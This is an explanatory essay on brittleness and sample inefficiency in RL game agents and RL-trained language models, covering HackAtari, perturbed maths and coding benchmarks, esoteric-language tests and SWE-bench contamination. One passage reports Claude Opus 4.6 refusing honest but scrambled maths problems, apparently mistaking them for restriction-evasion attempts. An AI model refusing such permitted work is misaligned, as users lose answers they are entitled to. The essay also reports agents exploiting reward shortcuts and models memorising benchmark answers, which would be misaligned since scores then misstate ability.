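Blüml and colleagues objected that earlier studies had mostly made games harder or more complicated, so a drop in score might only mean that an agent was slow to adapt. They built HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games in which most of the changes are simplifications. The games' source code isn't public, so they changed values in the console's memory while a game was running, which can freeze an enemy, move an object or change its colour.

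The collection has more than 200 variants, and the researchers tested agents on about 30 of them, spread over 17 games. Other groups had already trained and published most of the agents, including versions of DQN and an IMPALA agent. The researchers trained the rest with PPO, a widely used deep RL algorithm. All the agents had practised for 200 million frames on the original games. The table gives typical scores before and after some of the changes.

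| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

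In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her joey while monkeys attack her. She also earns points for punching monkeys, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents learn to prefer this to reaching the joey. When the researchers removed the monkeys, the kangaroo could climb to her joey without being attacked, but the agents scored almost nothing.

It is hard to predict which changes will hurt an agent's performance. Turning all of Breakout's bricks red made little difference to the PPO agent, which scored 413 instead of 391, but turning the paddle and ball red ruined its play.

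For the human comparison, the researchers recruited ordinary players aged 18 to 73 online and gave each one game. They reported 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. The players practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played a variant for 15 minutes.

The comparison covered 15 games with one variant each. People's scores rose sharply on 11 of them and clearly on two more. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars that chase the player constantly but also gives a higher reward for each robbery. They fell noticeably on Ms. Pac-Man, where the variant has a different maze, though every deep RL agent's score fell more than people's did.

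The IMPALA agent held up best among the agents that learn directly from pixels, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. Its average on the variants remained above the level of expert human players despite these losses, partly because an agent that starts at several times the human score can lose half of it and stay ahead. A few of the changes also raised its score sharply. On one variant of Asterix, it went from about 3,500 to 240,000.

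Some features of the study's design favour its conclusion. The researchers chose the 15 variants partly because most agents had done badly on them and they expected people to cope, so "10 out of 15" does not estimate how often a random small change would ruin an agent's performance. People also played the variant last, after almost half an hour of the original, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. They could keep learning while they played the variant, whereas the agents' networks no longer changed. These features do not explain why an agent that has mastered Freeway can fail to cross a road when all the cars are stationary.

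### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong shows most clearly how an agent can play well for the wrong reason. The program that controls the opponent's paddle moves it up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is nearly always a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can therefore return the ball by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

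Blüml and colleagues changed Pong so that the opponent's paddle stayed still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This would hardly trouble a person, because the ball moves exactly as before. But on a scale from −21 to 21, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15, so agents that had won easily now lost almost as heavily. They had relied on a shortcut, like the network that detected animals by their blurry backgrounds.

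Looking inside the network may not expose this kind of mistake. Researchers often map the parts of the screen that most influence an agent's choices. For a PPO agent trained on Pong, such a map highlights the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sensible player. Blüml and colleagues concluded that only a change to the game could reveal which of these three objects the agent depended on.

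Not every agent took the shortcut. The IMPALA agent's score fell only from 9 to 6, although it had been the weakest of the three on the ordinary game.

### Did the agents learn only surface regularities?

The Boxing and Pong results support the sceptics' claim that agents learn surface regularities rather than concepts, because a boxer's colour and the position of an opponent's paddle don't affect what a player should do. An agent with a working concept of the ball would keep following it whatever the opponent did.

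But an agent may also recognize the objects and still choose bad moves once they are rearranged, as in Marcus's Breakout example. Kansky and colleagues partly tested this by giving a second A3C agent extra input that marked which pixels belonged to the ball, the bricks, the walls and the parts of the paddle. It did better with the raised paddle, scoring 11.1 instead of 0.6, but no better with the added wall.

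Blüml and colleagues found something similar with agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels as input. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, and one type that decides using simple branching rules lost less than 30% of its performance on 9 of the 15 games. But all of them still did much worse after most changes to gameplay. Evidently an agent has to work out how to play around a wall as well as recognize it.

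A network that fails on a changed game may still have learned things that help it master that game with more training. Farebrother and colleagues took DQN agents trained on the default games and trained them further on other modes. Some of these agents had been trained with regularization, which discourages a network from fitting accidental details, for instance by switching off some of its units at random during training. After 50 million more frames on the hard Freeway mode, the regularized agents scored 25.4, while networks trained on that mode alone for 100 million frames scored 7.5. Without regularization the benefit was less consistent, and on Hero the earlier training did more harm than good. Learning a game's concepts should help at least this much with a new version, although a person usually needs no retraining.

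A more basic objection to the sceptics' argument is that nothing in the agents' training rewarded generality. In ordinary Pong, watching the opponent's paddle earns as many points as watching the ball, so training gives an agent no reason to prefer the ball. Teaching it to follow the ball requires including some games in which the paddle is misleading. On this view, the failures are better evidence of what the agents practised than of what deep RL can learn.

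The experiments with levels support this. In CoinRun, the gap between old and new levels closed when the researchers added variety, though the agents, networks and algorithms stayed the same. In Amidar, Witty and colleagues trained an agent that made 50 random moves at the start of every practice game, to expose it to a wider range of positions. It scored almost twice as much as the standard agent on the edited boards. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues compared ordinary deep RL algorithms with schemes that other researchers had designed to make agents generalize, and the ordinary ones did better.

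Agents trained on varied levels learn to cope with whatever varied during practice, but may be as brittle as ever about the rest. According to *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents that practise on generated levels stop depending on particular levels but can come to depend on patterns in how the generator builds them. In CoinRun the coin always lay at the far right, and when researchers later moved it, agents still ran to the right. Variety is also hard to produce or unavailable in many settings. A game designer can generate 100,000 mazes, but an Atari game has fewer than ten official modes on average, and outside games somebody has to guess beforehand what might change.

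The comparison with people is also open to objection. The players in the HackAtari study had only a few minutes' experience of each game, but a lifetime among moving objects had already taught them that a ball keeps moving when an opponent stands still, and that a boxer in a red shirt is still a boxer. The agents began with random weights and learned only one game. The results therefore show how experienced adults compare with such networks, but they are much weaker evidence about which way of learning is better.

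This objection explains the gap but doesn't remove it. An agent's failure when the cars stop matters to anyone who relies on it, whatever the cause. But the explanation matters for the sceptics' next claim, that the fault lies in deep RL itself. If people cope because of what they already know, brittleness fits Kurenkov's complaint about starting from nothing at least as well as it fits Marcus's about neural networks. Experiments whose agents all started from random weights can't show which explanation is right.

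Agents trained on one fixed game often depend on surface regularities that happen to work there, and a high score on that game is not enough to tell whether they do. The claim that deep RL can learn nothing else is too strong, given the results with varied levels. Those results still partly support the sceptics, because a person doesn't need thousands of levels of a platform game to cope with the next one.

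### Agents trained from scratch, up to 2026

The HackAtari results suggest that the problem has persisted despite a decade of better algorithms. The agents ranged from DQN, from 2015, to i-DQN, a refinement of it published in 2025. On Pong with the frozen opponent, i-DQN's score fell from 19 to −18, slightly worse than DQN. At least most of the agents had also trained with a one-in-four chance that the game would repeat their previous action, the kind of precaution that Zhang and colleagues had found unreliable in 2018.

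The study's agents trained from scratch had each practised on a single unaltered game, so the results don't show how an agent trained on many variants would do. Blüml and colleagues also didn't test model-based agents such as Dreamer, which learn to predict what will happen in a game and plan using those predictions, though they describe such agents as better at coping with unfamiliar situations. This is a serious gap, because the Schema Network also planned from a learned model and did well on the altered versions of Breakout.

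There is little reason to expect an agent that practises a single fixed game to do better in 2026. Training still rewards any cue that works during practice, even a misleading one, and a larger network or a longer run does not change that. The IMPALA agent's results suggest that some designs are much less vulnerable than others, though Blüml and colleagues did not establish why.

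## Brittleness in language models trained with reinforcement

The test that revealed the Atari agents' brittleness, changing a mastered task and measuring the drop in performance, also works on language models. But an Atari agent has to discover from the pixels that the cars in Freeway have stopped, while a language model can read a description of the change in its prompt. The language model has also learned from far more varied material than 200 million frames of one game. A large drop in performance after a small change is therefore more surprising in a language model than in a game agent.

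### Reinforcement and imitation under changed rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran the closest equivalent of the game experiments in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a fairly small model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. In the first, a card game, the model had to write an equation that equals 24, using each of four playing cards once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model followed written directions through a city. Training used compass directions such as "northeast", and the test used relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated the current rule.

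The researchers trained two copies of the same starting model with equal amounts of computing. One learned by imitation (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), which trains a model to reproduce correct answers. The other learned by reinforcement, with a program that checked each answer, gave a reward and a comment, and let the model try again. They also ran tests in which the rules stayed the same but the images changed. The table gives the scores on the changed versions, in per cent. For navigation with new direction words, the score is the share of correct individual steps.

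| Task and change | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation as text, new direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images, new direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, red suits instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

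Training by imitation lowered the model's score on every changed version of the tasks, while training by reinforcement raised it on every one. In the text navigation task, imitation took the model from choosing four steps in five correctly to almost none, as complete a collapse as DQN's on Freeway. The critics had blamed deep RL for the brittleness of game agents, but here the same network was less brittle when trained with RL than with imitation.

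Some of the reinforcement results are modest. The trained model solved only 15% of card games under the new values. The table also compares each copy with the starting model, so it shows whether training helped on the changed version, not how much the change lowered the score. Part of the advantage came from repeated checks. In the card game, reinforcement raised the score on the changed rules by 6 points when the model could have up to ten checks per problem, but by only about half a point with a single check.

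Reinforcement also depended on the training that came before it. Chu and colleagues found that it failed completely on the raw pretrained model, whose long, rambling answers the checker couldn't score. It also failed to correct a model already trained too much by imitation, which kept applying the old rule. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, a 2026 reply, proposes narrowing the gap between the two methods by filtering the examples used for imitation. If it is right, some of the gap comes from the choice of examples, not the reward.

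### Altered mathematics and coding problems

The best-known method of altering solved problems comes from GSM-Symbolic (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues. To test whether models had memorized the questions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they took 100 of them and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the new versions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as evidence that the models couldn't really reason.

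Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) argue in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* that this conclusion was too quick. They retested 20 of the models, accounting for differences in question difficulty, and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The new versions of the questions also tended to contain larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder, and accounting for that removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. Farebrother and colleagues faced the same problem with Atari's Hero.

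Most of those 20 models were small and are now old. More recent studies include reasoning models, which laboratories train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. *TREAT* (2025) altered the code in programming problems and found that GPT-5 scored 99.5% on the originals and averaged the same on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.1% on the originals and lost 2.8% on average. Models that answered directly lost much more: 21% for GPT-4o and 28% for DeepSeek-V3.

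The two DeepSeek models are the most useful to compare because both were built from the same pretrained network. The gap between them must therefore come from the later training or from the long reasoning that R1 writes before it answers. TREAT doesn't separate these two causes, and in practice they go together, because R1 learned to reason at length largely through reinforcement.

Changes of wording still lower the best models' scores. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice tests, using typing errors, extra spaces and paraphrases among other changes. The drop in GPT-5's average score ranged from under 1% to about 9%, depending on the type of change. The 9% figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 4% to 17%.

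Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made more drastic changes to problems from the AIME, the American mathematics competition on which DeepSeek tested R1-Zero. They changed the layout or wording of the text in 13 ways but kept the mathematics the same. Some versions had "not not" inserted before adjectives, some mixed two problems together word by word, and others ran the text back and forth across a grid. Where a version needed decoding, the prompt explained how.

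GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two open-weight reasoning models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. These two handled substituted words fairly well but did badly on text broken up into single letters, probably because language models process text as tokens and rarely encounter words in pieces. Even Gemini scored 99% on 2024 problems when the text snaked across the grid horizontally but 65% when it snaked vertically.

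Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training makes it treat scrambled text as an attempt to get round its restrictions. If so, the refusals wouldn't be a failure of reasoning, but a user with an honest question still wouldn't get an answer.

A person would readily notice these changes. A mathematician could decode a problem written vertically in a grid, but would find it tedious and might make mistakes. Reordering the clues of a logic puzzle is a fairer test of brittleness in the strict sense. In *RiddleBench* (2025), this reduced the score of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 42.5% to 35.8% on puzzles about family relationships and from 17.7% to 14.0% on puzzles about seating plans. Adding one irrelevant sentence also lowered the seating score, but raised the family score by 2.7 points.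 The model had mastered neither type of puzzle, so these results are weak evidence of brittleness on tasks a model has mastered.

The nearest equivalent of the simplified Atari games is in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which changed famous mathematical and logical puzzles so that their answers became trivial. The models were very good at the originals but tended to fail on the easy versions, and the patterns in their mistakes suggested that they had memorized the famous puzzles. The Kangaroo agents' performance collapsed in much the same way once the monkeys were gone. The models tested included reasoning models, although newer ones have since replaced them.

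Performance can fall further in long exchanges than on single questions. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) disrupted scientific work spread over many turns, for example by confusing correlation with causation or by steering the model towards faulty reasoning. Under one type of disruption, GPT-5.6's score fell from 89% to 32% on the worst-affected measure and from 95% to 85% on the least-affected. Another type lowered its score by only about seven points. Misleading arguments can also fool competent people, so these losses are not all brittleness, but they occurred in one of the newest models.

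### Unfamiliar programming languages

In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave models simple tasks but changed the programming language. They used Brainfuck, which has only eight commands and works by moving along a row of memory cells and changing the numbers in them, and Befunge, in which a program can run in any direction across a two-dimensional grid. Six models had to write short programs after reading the rules and some examples.

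In Brainfuck, five of the models never scored above 13% on any task. The exception was o1, which OpenAI had trained extensively with reinforcement learning. It copied a five-character input correctly 95% of the time and printed two-letter words about two times in three, but it sorted five items correctly in only 1% of attempts. In Befunge, o1 had no such advantage. GPT-4o printed words at least as well, and no model scored above 2% on programs for factorials or Fibonacci numbers, which are beginners' exercises in Python.

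Han and colleagues concluded that language models tie their reasoning to familiar ways of expressing things, and they want to train reasoning by reinforcement from the start. In a simpler example they also cite, many models told to count the items in a list from 1 still write code that counts from 0, as Python normally does. A competent programmer might slip once or twice but would easily understand the idea.

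Newer models did no better under similar conditions. In *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), the best models solved all 80 programming problems in Python and JavaScript, but the best score in five obscure languages was 11%. Given only the documentation, GPT-5.4 solved 2 of the 80 in Brainfuck, and it solved nothing beyond the easiest group of problems.

Three months later, a follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), gave models an ordinary programmer's working conditions. Each model could edit files, run its programs any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and averaged 99.7% over four languages. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 87%.

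Often the two models solved a problem by writing a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a Brainfuck program by hand, which failed the tests, and then used Python to generate a much longer one, which passed. Python can keep track of which memory cell holds which number, which is the hard part of writing Brainfuck by hand. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4 solved only 29 of the 80 problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27.

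Weaker models didn't find the method by themselves, and a written description of it hardly helped them. Ready-made Python tools for generating code helped some of them a great deal. With these tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems, up from 12, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7, up from 4.

These are imperfect tests of brittleness, because most Python programmers would also struggle to write Brainfuck by hand. But the results show how much a failure can depend on the test conditions. GPT-5.4 solved 2, 29 or 79 of 80 problems depending on whether it could run its code and whether it could write generators, so a sceptic who saw only the first result would have badly underestimated it.

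Scores on familiar work predicted little about how well models did in obscure programming languages. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of repairing software, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 76.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.6%. Kimi averaged 11% on the obscure languages.

### Benchmark problems that models had already seen

SWE-bench Verified also illustrates a problem that game researchers knew well, that agents can memorize their practice levels. Language models may do the same with a benchmark when its problems, and sometimes the answers, appear in their training text. Researchers call this overlap contamination.

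SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to the risk that models have seen the answers in training. Each of its 500 problems is a real fault reported in a public Python project. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the repair, and hidden tests check its fix. But the original repair is also public, in the places where laboratories collect code for training.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* presented evidence that models had learned some of the benchmark's answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, to draw out details they could only have seen in training. In some cases, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

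OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly when the project had introduced that setting. The answer was correct, but a programmer working only from the description could hardly have found it.

The benchmark had another fault, which pushed scores down instead of up. OpenAI examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, and OpenAI didn't audit the rest. Many tests accepted only one way of writing the repair, and others checked for things that nobody had asked for. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, had estimated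 an error rate of 5% to 10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Careful testing solves only part of this problem. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history so that a model can't look up the repair during the test, but neither step removes what the model learned in training. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination. OpenAI later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

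Contamination makes altered problems more useful, since a memorized answer no longer works once the question changes. It also makes a drop in score harder to interpret. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, attributes such drops either to a lack of robustness or to overfitting to public datasets. The common remedy it describes is to add altered problems to the training data. This is like adding practice levels in CoinRun and probably has the same limits.

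### How the losses compare with those of game agents

When their tasks are changed, the best language models lose far less performance than the Atari agents did. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average over 13 changes to mathematics problems, while even IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 HackAtari games. The losses of Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B were closer to IMPALA's than to GPT-5.4's.

The figures are not directly comparable, though. An Atari score builds up over a whole game, so repeating one mistake can wipe it out, while a mathematics score averages over separate problems. Blüml and colleagues chose their variants partly because agents had failed on them, whereas Golikov and colleagues tested every model on the same 13 changes. The language models could also read about most of the changes beforehand. The HackAtari study checked whether people could cope with the changes, while the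 studies of language models mostly assume that they would.

Game-playing agents and language models can both do worse on an easier version of a familiar task. Both can also score highly by relying on something that has little to do with the skill being tested, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong or a remembered fix. The main difference is that these failures were common in agents trained on one fixed game but have become the exception in the strongest reasoning models, at least on short problems with clear answers.

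### Whether brittleness has shrunk or moved

A sceptic can read the results on memorized puzzles, scrambled letters and Brainfuck as support for Marcus's view that neural networks fail on problems unlike their training examples. On this view, language models seem robust because their training examples cover so much. Even GPT-5.4's success in Brainfuck came from turning an unfamiliar problem into a Python problem, a kind it had seen very often.

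One reply to the sceptics is that a good programmer would do the same. People also deal with unfamiliar tasks by relating them to familiar ones, and nobody told GPT-5.4 to write generators. The sceptical account also doesn't easily explain why the losses on altered mathematics and code were small, because the researchers made those changes after the fact and some of the layouts must be rare in any training data. Długosz and colleagues add that general claims about whether language models can reason are premature when the models fail in such different ways.

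Marcus can still claim some credit for the Brainfuck result. A language model that writes a Python program, runs it and corrects it is roughly the kind of hybrid system he proposed. Without such a program, two of the strongest models of early 2026 solved only about a third of the problems.

On balance, the evidence suggests that brittleness has shrunk considerably in the strongest models and that the remaining brittleness is uneven. The best models now perform only slightly worse when numbers are changed or questions are rephrased. They do much worse on unusual layouts, long exchanges with misleading content, and easy questions that look like famous hard ones. These weaknesses differ from model to model, so a test of Gemini wouldn't have predicted that Claude would refuse to answer. Failures were hard to predict in Atari too, but testing soon exposes an agent that fails on most variants.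 A model that fails on only a few can pass many tests before the problem shows.

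## Sample hunger: how much experience the agents needed

Sample hunger, the need for far more practice than a person, is the easiest of the sceptics' three complaints to measure, but the figures people give for it vary widely. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours, but in that time it got through practice that would take a person thousands of years.

Claims about how much experience an agent needed use different measures. The number of episodes is how many games, or attempts at a problem, the agent completes. Simulated time is how long all that play would take at normal speed. Compute is the processor time that training uses to run the game, choose moves and adjust the network.

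AlphaZero played about 44 million games in nine hours of chess training, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). A person playing day and night, at an hour a game, would need about 5,000 years to play that many. Silver and colleagues reached this speed by generating games on 5,000 of Google's specialized chips at once, which amounts to about five years of work for a single chip. The program was already ahead of Stockfish after four hours and about 20 million games. The game count also leaves out the many positions that the network evaluated while searching for each move but that never appeared on the board.

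In other cases, agents need few episodes, but each one takes a lot of computing. Irpan cited a system that learned to design neural networks in 12,800 tries. He considered this very efficient, but each try meant training a whole network to completion.

### Eighty-three hours of Atari

Irpan's figure of 83 hours comes from Rainbow, an Atari agent that combined DQN with six later improvements. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, trained a separate copy on each of 57 games, with the same settings throughout. They tracked the median human-normalized score, so that at 100% the agent matched a human expert on about half of the games. Irpan read off their chart that Rainbow got there after about 18 million frames. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and

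18,000,000 ÷ 60 = 300,000 seconds ≈ 83 hours.

That is 83 hours for each game, with nothing carried over to the next. The previous record was 70 million frames, or 13 and a half days. The original DQN never reached a median of 100%, even after 200 million frames, the usual length of an Atari training run. At normal speed that is about 39 days of play without a break, and all 57 games would take six years.

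DQN did not adjust its network during its first 200,000 frames. It pressed buttons at random for those 55 minutes of play, by the end of which most people would have the hang of the game.

Irpan's comparison with the few minutes that most people need to pick up a game overstates the gap somewhat, because scoring like an expert takes more practice. The professional tester whose scores set the 100% mark for DQN had practised each game for about two hours. Rainbow still needed roughly 40 times as much play.

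Simulated robots also needed a lot of experience, although they receive the exact position of every joint and don't have to interpret images. Irpan reported that the standard exercises took between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn. One project that taught simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles used 64 processors for over 100 hours.

### Centuries of StarCraft and Dota

Agents that played harder games needed far more experience. When DeepMind announced an early version of AlphaStar in January 2019, it said each agent had played up to 200 years of StarCraft, on top of what it had learned by imitating human players. OpenAI said OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2.

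| Agent | Experience | Equivalent in continuous play |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, to reach the median human score | 18 million frames per game | 83 hours |
| Standard Atari training run | 200 million frames per game | 39 days |
| AlphaStar, early version | up to 200 years per agent | up to 200 years |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | about 5,000 years, at an hour a game |
| OpenAI Five | about 45,000 years | about 45,000 years |

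These numbers are the sceptics' best evidence of sample hunger. A professional Dota player has perhaps a few years of total playing time, so OpenAI Five had at least several thousand times as much.

The 45,000 years of Dota took a less extraordinary amount of computation. OpenAI estimated that adjusting the network took 770 petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 770 days. This is about 7 × 10²² operations, not counting those used to run the games. Pretraining a recent OpenAI language model takes about 10²⁵ operations, or 150 times as many, according to *How Well Does RL Scale?* by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord.

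### Learning an Atari game in two hours

Irpan expected agents to need less experience if they could learn a model of their environment and practise inside it, but he thought good models were hard to learn, especially from images. Researchers soon had a standard test of how well agents learn from little experience. It allows an agent 100,000 moves in each of 26 Atari games. Each move lasts four frames, which makes 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play, per game. According to *CURL* (2020), one of the early agents tested this way was Rainbow, with its settings retuned for short training.

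EfficientZero, described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), was the first agent to beat the human average after this much play. Its mean score was about 190% of the human reference and its median was somewhat above 100%. It looks ahead as AlphaZero does in chess, but it has to learn to predict the consequences of its moves, whereas AlphaZero is given the rules. It also trains its predictions to match what the game does next, so it can learn from every frame, even when no points are scored.

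DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), also learns a model of the game, then trains its policy on sequences the model generates, so a small amount of real play yields a large amount of imagined play. After two hours of real play, its mean score across games was above the human level, but its median was only about half the human level. Hessel and colleagues explain that the two can differ so much because agents score many times as much as people in a few games, such as Atlantis, and these games dominate the mean.

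*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, a descendant of DQN that does not use a model. BBF has a much larger network than its predecessor and trains far more on the same experience, updating the network eight times for every move, whereas DQN updates once every four moves. To stop the network from relying too heavily on its earliest experience, the researchers partly reset its weights from time to time. BBF's average score, excluding the best and worst quarters of its results, was slightly above the human score.

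All three agents started from random weights and needed about as much practice as the professional tester, so deep RL no longer needs vast experience to play Atari games well. Tessler, whose reply to Irpan had pointed to such progress, noted that slightly altering the camera images during training worked better for simulated robots than much more complicated methods.

These agents need fewer frames because they do more computation per frame, either by simulating play or by going over the same frames many more times. The researchers who set up the test picked the 26 games partly because existing methods could learn them. They left out the notoriously hard Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to carry out a long series of correct actions before scoring at all.

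### Attempts at problems instead of games

For language models, an episode is an attempt at a problem. According to DeepSeek-AI's published account of R1-Zero, each training step used 512 attempts, 16 at each of 32 problems, and training lasted roughly 10,000 steps. The model therefore made about 5 million attempts, around an eighth of the number of games AlphaZero played to learn chess. The problems came from a collection of about 80,000 in mathematics, programming, science and logic, so the model tried each one about 60 times on average.

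R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 512 chips for about 200 hours, or some 100,000 chip-hours. Training DeepSeek-V3, the model it started from, had taken 2.8 million. Reinforcement learning therefore added less than 4% to the computing used, and it produced all of R1-Zero's improvement on the AIME.

Five million attempts is still far more than a pupil would make, since nobody preparing for a mathematics competition works through 80,000 problems 60 times each. But much of the improvement may need far fewer problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had already specialized in mathematics, on a single problem. Its accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a collection of about 1,200 problems, which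 included this one, gave the same result.

Although the model trained on only one problem, it made 128 attempts at it in every step for over a thousand steps, or more than 100,000 episodes in all. The researchers also chose the problem by first training a model on the whole collection and ranking the problems by how much its success on them varied. Still, a single problem cannot contain the mathematics needed for 500 others, so the model must have had most of that ability beforehand. Reinforcement learning made it use the ability more reliably.

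### Fifteen trillion tokens

The obvious objection is that counting only the reinforcement stage makes a language model look far more efficient than it is. Rainbow spent its 83 hours learning from scratch, and a language model does the equivalent during pretraining.

Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for two hours a day reads about 770 million words in 70 years, so Llama 3 was trained on as much text as about 15,000 such people would read in that time.

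Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and the guest in the interview, thinks the comparison with a human lifetime is unfair, because people don't start from nothing either. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, an ability it got from evolution rather than from trial and error. He calls pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement can work. Patel objected that the human genome is only about three gigabytes, far too small to hold the connections of a brain. He thinks evolution supplies a way of learning but leaves the knowledge to be acquired, whereas pretraining supplies both.

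If Patel is right, a child still learns far more from each word than a language model does, and the sceptics' complaint about sample hunger now applies to pretraining. But the hunger matters less in practice there, because the text already exists and nobody has to generate it by playing. A laboratory can also pretrain a model once and then train it by reinforcement on any number of tasks, whereas Hessel and colleagues had to start again from random weights for each of 57 games.

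Karpathy drew a similar lesson from his own work. He told Patel that the field's years of training agents on games were "a misstep". At OpenAI he had worked on training an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, as part of Universe, the project that Irpan had heard was too difficult. Rewards were so rare that an agent pressing keys at random would use huge amounts of computing and learn nothing. Developers now train such agents successfully, he said, because they start from a language model.

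### How much a model learns from each token

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord directed the complaint at the reinforcement learning stage itself. His argument counts bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

During pretraining, the model is given the correct token after each prediction. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most tokens are fairly predictable from the text before them, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model may produce 10,000 tokens or more before it receives feedback on whether the answer was right. That feedback is worth at most 1 bit, or at most 0.0001 bits per token. For long programming tasks, which Ord guesses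 take about a million tokens each, the figure is a hundred times lower. He concluded that reinforcement learning provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information for the same amount of computing.

Even 1 bit is the best case. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This reaches 1 bit when p is one half and falls towards zero as success becomes very rare or nearly certain. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would be right once in a thousand attempts and would get about 0.01 bits from each. At R1-Zero's starting accuracy of 15.6%, the figure is 0.62 bits, over 50 times as much. The same calculation explains much of why the game agents needed so much experience. An agent with random weights rarely earns a reward, so most of its early experience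 contains almost no information about how to play.

Karpathy, who called reinforcement learning "terrible" in the same interview, objected to how it uses the single bit. If a model makes a hundred attempts at a problem and three reach the right answer, training makes every token in those three more likely, including the wrong turns the model took before it recovered. He described this as "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who solved the problem would review the work and note which parts had been useful.

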